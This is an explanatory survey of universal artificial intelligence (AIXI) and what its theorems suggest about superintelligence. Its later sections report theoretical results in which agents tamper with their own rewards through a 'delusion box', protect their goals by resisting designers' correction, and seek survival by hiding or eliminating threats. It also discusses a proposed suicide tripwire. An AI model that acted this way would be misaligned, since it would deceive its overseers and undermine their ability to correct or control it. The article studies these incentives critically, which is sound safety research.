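# Universal artificial intelligence as a tool for studying superintelligence: uses, limits and the case for more research

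## What universal agents are and why they are studied

Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is the mathematical theory of agents that learn and act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI begins with no knowledge of the world. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about that world, drops the programs that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer, however fast, could carry out this procedure exactly. Researchers study AIXI because they can prove theorems about it, some of which are relevant to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds human ability across virtually all tasks.

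Hutter built AIXI by combining two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that already knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction gives a way to assign those probabilities when they are not known in advance. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but conceded that it could not be computed. A later textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". How much can be learned from AIXI about machines that people can build depends on the details of its definition.

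### Actions, observations and rewards

UAI uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent chooses one action from a fixed, finite list, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image or a chess position, and a numerical reward. The environment is whatever turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards, such as a board game, a stock market or a room full of people. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

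*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a coin game. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing, and the player learns the goal only from these rewards. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are strongly biased, a good learner will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

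Textbook reinforcement learning usually adds assumptions that make learning easier, for instance that the latest observation reveals everything relevant about the present situation, that the rules never change, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. UAI makes none of these assumptions. An action may matter a thousand cycles later, and one wrong move may close off all further reward. UAI does keep one large simplification that holds for no physical machine. AIXI is a dualistic agent, which means that it stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it, so nothing in the environment can alter the agent.

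### Every program is a hypothesis

An agent in an unknown environment has to guess how the environment works, and past data alone never determine which guess is right. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everybody adds 2 and answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer the first rule because it is simpler, a preference philosophers call Occam's razor. Solomonoff quantified this preference.

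The hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program q of length ℓ(q) bits starts with weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program, for example, has weight 1/1,024. Each extra bit halves the weight, but no program has weight zero. These starting weights are called the universal prior, because in statistics a "prior" is the set of probabilities one holds before seeing any data.

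The weights then change with the data according to Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and the weights are rescaled to add up to one. For a deterministic program, the multiplier is 1 if the program reproduces the data exactly and 0 if it does not. Learning therefore eliminates the programs that don't fit the data and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. The same method handles noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. Prediction by this method is called Solomonoff induction.

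The method has strong guarantees. Suppose that a computable probability distribution generates the data, and that a predictor who knew this distribution from the start would make E errors. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that Solomonoff induction makes at most E errors plus a surplus that grows only like the square root of E. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a bound on regret, which is how much worse a learner does than a chosen comparison. It shows that the regret of an idealised form of Solomonoff induction against any rival predictor cannot exceed the information about the data that was already built into the rival.

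Some programs produce a stretch of output and then fall silent, and this leaves a mark on the mathematics. With ordinary probabilities, the chance of a history equals the sum of the chances of all its one-step continuations. If some programs produce the history so far and then nothing more, the continuations add up to less than that. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is a semimeasure:

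$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

Here x is a history, a runs over the possible next symbols, and ν gives the probability of each string. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can tell which programs are faulty, so they can't all be thrown out at the start.

It is an open question what the missing probability stands for. It can be interpreted as a chance that the interaction ends, in effect the agent's death, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter show how much the first interpretation can matter, using an environment that offers two actions. The first safely gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the first cycle's reward is weighted by a half, the second's by a quarter and so on, always choosing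 the safe action has a value of 1, while always choosing the risky one has a value of only two thirds. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability in AIXI's own beliefs corresponds to any real danger.

### Choosing an action

AIXI adds planning to Solomonoff induction. Its programs receive the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, and the agent searches through possible futures for the best next step. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

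$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. U is the universal machine, q is a program, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one course of events, from the first cycle to the last, and adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Since the course of events includes the real past, the sum excludes any program that conflicts with it. The square bracket contains the total reward still to come. To its left, maximisation and summation alternate. Each "max" picks the best action available at that point, and each "Σ" averages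 over what the environment may send back. A chess program similarly alternates between its own best move and the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over possible replies instead of assuming the worst one. The leftmost "arg max" returns the best action itself instead of its value. The weights do not add up to one, but rescaling them would multiply every action's value by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

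A toy case with two actions, A and B, and three programs shows the machinery at work.

| Program length | Starting weight | Rewards under this program | Probability after A has paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | Neither action ever pays | 0 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | A always pays 1, B pays 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | A pays 1 in the first cycle; from then on only B pays 1 | 0.2 |

In the first cycle, B yields no reward under any of the three programs, while A yields a reward under two of them, so the agent tries A and receives 1. That refutes the 2-bit program, although it was the simplest. The remaining two programs have weights 1/8 and 1/32, which give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the next cycle, A therefore has an expected reward of 0.8 and B of 0.2. Both programs fit the evidence equally well, so the agent prefers A only because the program that predicts a reward for A is two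 bits shorter.

Now suppose that two cycles remain. Either action's reward will reveal which program is running, so the agent can choose the rewarded action in the final cycle. Starting with A yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 on average, and starting with B yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A fixed plan to play A twice would yield only 1.6. The extra 0.2 comes from being able to react to the first reward, which the formula allows by placing each "max" after the observations that precede it. For the same reason, AIXI needs no special rule for exploration. It tries something new only when the information is expected to increase later reward by at least as much as the reward given up to get it.

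### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

If the 5-bit program in the toy case were the true one, AIXI would choose A in the second cycle and get nothing, while an agent that switched to B for no good reason would get 1. Legg and Hutter give a similar example. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note each time they say "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "Yes", and the man shoots them. A player who had failed to spot the pattern might have said "No" and survived.

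The guarantee is therefore about an average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, states that no agent achieves a higher expected total reward than the universal agent when one averages over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents will do better in some individual environments. The result is close to a definition, since the agent is built to maximise that average. It is interesting because the average is so broad, though the choice of weights is its weak point.

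A second guarantee, according to Hutter, is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak standard, and Hutter conceded in 2012 that some known notions of optimality were weaker than desirable while others were too strong for any agent to meet. Researchers had hoped for the stronger result that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but Meulemans and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an unlucky choice of prior can prevent this.

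### Why no computer can run it

No computer, however fast, can calculate the sum over programs exactly. To use a program as a hypothesis, one must find out what it outputs, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually finish or run forever. However long one waits, some program that has printed nothing so far may still turn out to match the history. One can add up the weights of matching programs as they are found, and the total will approach the true value from below, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go.

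Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated. A quantity is limit-computable if an ordinary program can produce provisional answers that eventually settle, even though one never knows when they have. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since a model that fails it could not guide practical work. They showed that the standard agent with an unending future is not limit-computable, although Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012. There are two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than computing either value to any given precision. Second, the original definition of long-run value assumed that the interaction never ends, which is itself hard to check.

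Both problems can be solved. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best need not detect ties, and a different definition of value removes the assumption of endless survival. The resulting near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable, which means that a program can approach the right answer. This matters a good deal for the theory because it makes "approximating AIXI" meaningful, but it gives engineers little reassurance, since the program may need longer than the age of the universe.

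### A scale of intelligence with AIXI at the top

The same ingredients yield a way to score any agent. Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy, and E is the set of computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence, Υ, is thus its expected reward across all these environments, with simpler ones counting more.

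Legg and Hutter test the formula against intuition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine, also scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher than both. A learner that also looks two steps ahead does better still, for instance on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward and climbing gives none until the ride down. AIXI has the highest score, but this is not independent evidence for the measure, since Legg and Hutter acknowledge that Υ descends from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter built to mirror AIXI's equations. The score is incomputable because K is incomputable.

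The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but reject the theory's reliance on Occam's razor. In their view, "simplicity" is a vague word, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. This objection can be partly answered, because some tilt towards simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all get equal weight, and since only finitely many programs have any given length, every possible weighting must give very long programs vanishingly little. But this argument does not require the weight to halve with each extra bit, or determine which programming language to use when counting the bits. Changing the language alters the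 length of every program by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Defenders of the theory have usually treated that amount as harmless, but it could matter for an agent that may have only one chance to avoid a fatal mistake.

### Reasons for studying an agent that nobody can build

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) made the first sustained case for using AIXI in safety work. Muehlhauser and Hibbard observed that AI safety consisted mostly of testing and formal verification, which both need a particular system to work on, so neither offers foresight about systems that do not exist yet. To provide that foresight, they proposed using what the engineer Eric Drexler had named exploratory engineering, the study of what known laws imply about devices that nobody can yet make.

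Studying a technology before anyone can build it has worked before. In 1959 Richard Feynman worked out that the laws of physics allow writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Theorists worked out the mathematics of spaceflight before Sputnik. Turing described what computers could and could not do several years before anybody built one, and since the 1980s researchers have designed algorithms for quantum computers that did not yet exist.

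Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that the original AIXI agent is uncomputable and "therefore not a subject of exploratory engineering", since the laws of nature do not permit it. They rest their case on variants that assume a world with a finite amount of information, which a finite computation could handle in principle, and they maintain that the safety results they cite carry over to these variants. They do not discuss another difference between AIXI and their examples. Every spacecraft must obey the laws of motion that the early theorists used, but a future AI system need not maximise expected reward under a universal prior. A better parallel, which they mention in passing, is the computer scientist Butler Lampson's use of theoretical models in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem", the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. Later engineers could learn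 from Lampson's models what to look for, although the models did not predict what any given machine would do. Theorems about AIXI can be useful in the same way even if no future system closely resembles it.

Genewein and colleagues give a different reason, which relies less on analogy. They argue that researchers can reduce uncertainty about superintelligence in two ways. One is to extrapolate trends in present systems. They estimate conservatively that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so another decade of the trend would multiply it by ten billion. But a superintelligence may be very different from a scaled-up version of present systems. The other way is to bound superintelligence from above, with a theory of the best that any agent could do. Legg–Hutter intelligence then provides a continuous scale,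 on which human-level AI and superintelligence are at different points below AIXI.

No system can exceed AIXI's average score, and none can learn from data more efficiently on average than Solomonoff induction. These bounds may be too high to be informative, though. Genewein and colleagues list other limits, such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the slowness of physical experiments, that would constrain a real superintelligence long before it came near AIXI. They also point out that a specialised system can beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, and that AIXI's advantage is assured only as the tests grow broader. They add that because AIXI is a learning method, it is fairer to compare it with the whole procedure that trains a language model than with the finished model.

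Safety researchers mostly want to know how agents behave, and the bound on scores is less informative about that. Agents that score just below AIXI may not act as it would, because two agents can have nearly equal average scores and still behave quite differently in the one environment people care about. Applying a result about AIXI's behaviour to a real system therefore requires a further argument that the behaviour follows from some feature the two share, such as planning ahead for reward under uncertainty. Researchers have to check whether such an argument exists for each result.

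Genewein and colleagues compare the state of the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison fairly concedes the gap between theory and practice, but it makes UAI look somewhat better than it is. An engineer can calculate the thermodynamic limit for a particular engine and measure how far short the engine falls, while nobody can compute AIXI's score or that of any rival. Genewein and colleagues also list shortcomings more bluntly. AIXI is incomputable, and turning its insights into practical algorithms has proved hard; approximations have learned Pac-Man and other small games, but the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. Because AIXI is not itself a computable environment, it cannot represent itself, or another agent like itself, as part of the world it reasons about. Meulemans and colleagues address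 this gap. The average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one, but narrowing the set of worlds would require strong extra assumptions. The choice of universal machine, which theorists often dismiss as unimportant, may also matter in practice. Genewein and colleagues allow that someone may build superintelligence before the theory and the practice of deep learning meet. Hutter and Legg both co-wrote the report, which gives these concessions some weight.

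Hutter sometimes claims much more for the theory. In the abstract of a talk at AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, he writes that it "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". This is hard to reconcile with the list above, because an agent's inability to represent itself looks like a conceptual problem, and more computing power would not remove it.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that started in July 2026, takes what one of its founders calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. The founders argue that an agent acting for people in the open world must generalise correctly around dangers it has never met, because some mistakes are irreversible and it may not survive them. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no such traps, and no fast algorithms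 with proven guarantees exist for fully general environments. If they did, the founders write, they would study those instead. A reader of their announcement replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and they keep whatever training methods make that signal work, so on this view there is little reason to expect practical systems to develop into agents that care only about the reward itself. The founders' case for generality does not answer this objection, because it concerns the range of environments an agent can handle, while the objection is about the agent's goals.

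On any of these views, the formalism offers a chance to replace guesses with proofs. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward depended on its battery level and on a teacher's approval. He thought it would likely improve itself, since that would raise its reward, and would likely copy itself if it expected the copies to be useful. He also asked whether it might threaten the teacher to get more reward, but gave no answer. He thought it would likely not take drugs, in the sense of tampering with its own reward, because an early death would reduce its total reward. But in the same line he cited a 2011 paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed the question formally for several kinds of advanced agent and concluded that such agents would take direct control of their own inputs.

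## Whether a universal agent would deceive its own senses, rewrite itself or avoid death

Hutter's robot can raise its reward by pleasing the teacher or by tampering with whatever reports the teacher's approval. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several agents modelled on AIXI both options and worked out which one each agent would take. Hutter and his colleagues at the Australian National University later proved theorems about whether such an agent would rewrite its own goals and whether it would try to stay alive. The answers depend heavily on how the agent values its future, including some details that look like technicalities.

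### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagine a device, which they call the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the world's output through this program before passing it to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with any other, such as one that blanks out the camera or always reports a reward of 1. The box stands for any way the agent could tamper with its own inputs, including through access to the hardware that delivers the reward.

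Ring and Orseau then consider four agents that all plan as AIXI does. They differ in how they weight the future and in their utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future cycles. With the box it can set every reward to the maximum of 1, so only doubt about whether the box exists can stop it from using it. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, and honest work would earn it r̄ per cycle. Using the box is then worth at least p per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes full reward in a world without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 and about 91% if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to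 pass this threshold. This is a substantial assumption, because AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from doing so.

The goal-seeking agent receives utility only once, when its observations first pass a test, and each cycle of delay halves the amount. The test depends only on observations, so forged ones from the box also pass. If forging them takes three cycles and actually achieving the goal takes ten, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 (2⁻⁷) to the box existing.

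The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. In a complex world it would make many mistakes before it learned the rules. It therefore programs the box to output a trivial sequence, such as endless zeros, and predicts that.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It tries to refute as many hypotheses about the world as possible, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. The box shows it only what its own program produces, and blocks the signals it needs to distinguish between hypotheses.

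Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent, for example, covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they simply expect the learning version to behave similarly. The other three results rest on the assumption that utility depends only on what the agent senses. AIXI meets this assumption by definition, so the conclusion about AIXI is hard to avoid if we grant that it knows about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne gave a more explicit argument about control of the reward in 2022.

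When the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box, they must replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward, and can still observe the world as well as before. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who keeps the full ability to reason. This case is worse for safety, because an agent that can still see and plan can also protect its source of reward.

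Ring and Orseau show that a knowledge-seeking agent would take a real interest in the world, but its utility function gives no weight to the people who live there, and some very informative experiments would harm them. They therefore go too far in concluding that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a different remedy. The agent learns a model of the world and calculates utility from the state of that model, so a forged camera image no longer counts as success. But an agent that can rewrite itself might replace this utility function with one that a forgery would satisfy.

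### Agents whose code can change

Orseau and Ring studied self-rewriting in a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). In their model, the agent can change its own code, and the environment can read that code but not alter it. The environment can therefore reward the agent based on its code as well as its actions.

The paper's best-known example is the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong Wiki's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it, the agent is offered more utility than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into something that can only ever take one default action. If the offer is genuine, an agent that maximises utility accepts it. If the agent has misjudged the situation, it ends up with very low utility and can no longer do anything about it. The agent is mortal in the sense that it can destroy its own capacity to pursue its utility.

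In the delusion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the agent's code. This makes the code part of the world, but an infinitely fast machine outside the world still runs it, so the setup is only a step towards modelling an agent as part of the world it reasons about. To see what such an agent would care about, they compare a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

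The comparison uses a deliberately simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can be either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The original code keeps the box at 1, so the agent gets a reward of 1 in exactly those cycles in which its code is intact. The survival agent gets its utility in the same cycles, so the two agents behave identically, and the reward-seeker acts as if staying intact were its only purpose.

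This argument is valid for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau extrapolate from it when they suggest that real reinforcement learners with a delusion box could behave the same way "under reasonable circumstances". The result also depends on the simpleton setting the box to 0. If the replacement code left the box at 1, the original agent would lose nothing and have no reason to resist the change.

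The other agents are harder to classify. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box undisturbed, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to find one. A prediction-seeking agent must look at the world to stay safe, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. Even the pure survival agent has a weakness, because in a world that deletes its code for one cycle whenever it tries a certain action, it will eventually stop trying that action for good and never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

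### Three ways to value a rewritten self

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and proves that it holds for only one of three natural agent designs.

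In their model, every action has two parts: a move in the world and a choice of what the agent will be in the next cycle. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, including adopting a new policy or utility function. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but it is useful because an agent that declines to harm itself with unlimited powers will also decline with limited ones.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that each cycle is a whole game, that the agent wins 60% of its games, and that each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A utility of 1 in every game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so playing without the rewrite is worth 6. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason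 to play well. If it then wins only 10% of its games, its play is worth 1 by the original utility function.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will really have | 6 | 1 |

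The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Its value for an action is

$$Q_t^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\text{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

where u_t is the current utility function, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example), and V is the value of what follows if the next policy, π_{t+1}, is in control. The hedonistic formula uses the next utility function instead of the current one. The ignorant formula keeps the current utility function but uses the old policy instead of the next one.

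The third of the three theorems states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. Hibbard had already proved that one optimal agent, which changed itself only for a strict gain, would not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is just the expected utility that its designers wanted. The theorems are more useful for identifying design mistakes.

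*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) names three assumptions behind the result and points out that common learning methods violate them. First, the agent must use a model of the world to evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function. "Model-free" learners, which estimate the value of actions directly from experience, do not do this. Second, the agent must predict how a change to its code will affect its later choices. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does not, because it calculates as though all later choices will be optimal. Third, the utility function must not itself favour modifications, but one learned from data might. The theorem therefore does not show that intelligent systems in general will keep their goals.

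The existing results also assume that the agent knows what its modifications will do. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learners, points out that they cover only direct changes with predictable consequences. Researchers had hardly studied the more realistic case, in which an agent changes itself through ordinary actions whose effects it does not know at first. The results also assume that the agent optimises perfectly. An agent that occasionally makes mistakes may choose its successor badly, and that successor then makes all later choices, including the choice of the next successor. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents with such limits.

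Even where the theorem holds, it does not rule out the delusion box. A realistic chess agent will not rewrite its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Because the agent protects its original goal, it will also resist designers who specified that goal wrongly and want to correct it. It may also remove routines that make it explore or that update its goal as it learns, because both lower its expected utility as measured by its current goal. The ignorant agent lacks this motive to resist correction, since it plans as if nobody will ever change it. That assumption also leads it to damage itself by accident.

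### Death as missing probability

The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can sum to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses to model its environment stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. Their first theorem shows that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0. The zero arises because a future with no probability adds nothing to the expected total, so nobody has to program it into the agent.

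If an agent will receive a reward in every cycle whatever it does, adding the same constant to all rewards changes the value of every option equally and leaves its choice unchanged. But death has an implicit reward of zero, which stays fixed when the other rewards change, so adding a constant can affect whether the agent chooses to die. Suppose an agent has three cycles left and can take a good job with a reward of 0.6 per cycle, take a poor job with a reward of 0.3 per cycle, or switch itself off at once.

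| Option | Original rewards, between 0 and 1 | 1 subtracted from every reward | 1 subtracted, and death also scored −1 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good job | 1.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Poor job | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 | −3 |

With the original rewards, the agent takes the good job, and switching off is its worst option. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the good job 0.9 ahead of the poor one but makes switching off the best option. If the designers represent death explicitly and subtract 1 from its reward too, the original order returns.

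Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that knows its environment, the sign of the rewards determines whether it avoids death. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. The same effect occurs in practice in tasks that have an end. For example, a programmer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly may subtract one point for every step, and the robot then heads for the exit. The result is one of the easier ones to apply to real systems because it requires only that the ending count as zero while all other rewards are shifted, not a universal prior or unlimited computing power.

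AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying, and it does this badly. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and a world with a 10% chance of death in every cycle, so that its initial estimate of the risk is 5%. If the dangerous world is the real one and the agent survives for 20 cycles, the probability it gives to that world falls to about 11% and its estimate of the risk to about 1%, although the real risk is still 10%. Every cycle of survival is evidence for the safe world, and the only event that would be evidence for the dangerous world is the agent's death, from which it cannot learn. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk tends to zero along the course of action it follows, even if the true risk does not.

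AIXI becomes overconfident only if it takes risks and survives them. If it stands near a cliff and never jumps, its experience is consistent with jumping being either fatal or harmless, so it keeps its original doubts. The theorem depends on Bayesian updating by a learner that sees only the histories it survives, so a more practical Bayesian system could make the same mistake, at least if its only evidence about fatal risks is its own survival. A system that can learn from the failure of other copies would have better evidence.

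Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using the reversal for safety. Designers could give an agent only negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find out how, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Unlike other tripwires, this one does not require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. But the agent would have a strong incentive to end its existence by any means available. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. Their theorem also does not cover what such an agent does before it has found a way to die that is certain to work.

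### Missing probability as ignorance

The proposal assumes that the missing probability is the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret it as ignorance, in which case it could belong to any continuation of the history. The agent's beliefs then describe a family of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability.

To make decisions with such beliefs, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s for quantities that do not add up like ordinary probabilities. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

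$$\oint f\, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db$$

where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the agent's beliefs guarantee to a payoff of at least b. Consider a lottery that pays either 1 or 4 dollars. The agent gives probability 0.3 to the 4 dollars and 0.5 to the single dollar, and has no idea about the remaining 0.2. The first dollar is certain, since every outcome pays at least that much, and it contributes 1. The next three dollars have a guaranteed probability of only 0.3, so they contribute 0.9. The total is 1.9. The agent would get the same answer if it gave all the missing probability to the worst outcome, since 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. Treating the missing probability as a payoff of zero would give 1.7.

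The Choquet integral is therefore a pessimistic average that fills every gap with the worst outcome the rules allow. This can change the agent's decisions. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2. The death interpretation favoured the safe policy, with a value of 1 against 2/3 for the risky one. Under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation after the risky action still gives 1 per cycle, because the environment has no lower reward. If the hypothesis stops making predictions in the first cycle, the agent expects a total of 1. If it stops in the second, the agent expects 1.5, and so on. The average is 4/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. Solomonoff suggested ignoring hypotheses that make no prediction and rescaling the rest, which would raise the value of the risky policy to 2.

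Wyeth and Hutter prove that if 0 is one of the possible rewards and none are negative, the Choquet integral gives the same value as the usual formula, because the worst continuation yields no reward. We can therefore interpret the standard AIXI agent either as expecting to die or as being ignorant and expecting the worst.

The two interpretations give different results when rewards are negative. The definition of the Choquet integral implies that adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all policies by the same amount, because the rewards in the worst continuation change along with the others. If switching off in the job example meant only that the hypotheses stop making predictions, its value would drop from 0 to −3 after the subtraction, and the agent would still take the good job. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found would disappear, and their tripwire would no longer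 work.

Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI from rewards to other utility functions, which is useful for safety because designers may want to specify a goal directly. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future cannot make a large difference. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, for a payoff of 1 − 1/t in cycle t, it always does better by waiting one more cycle, but earns nothing if it never presses. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a program can approach the Choquet value from below. A program cannot always do this for the usual value under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. The theorem is a modest gain because it does not directly improve Leike and Hutter's result on approximating AIXI's behaviour.

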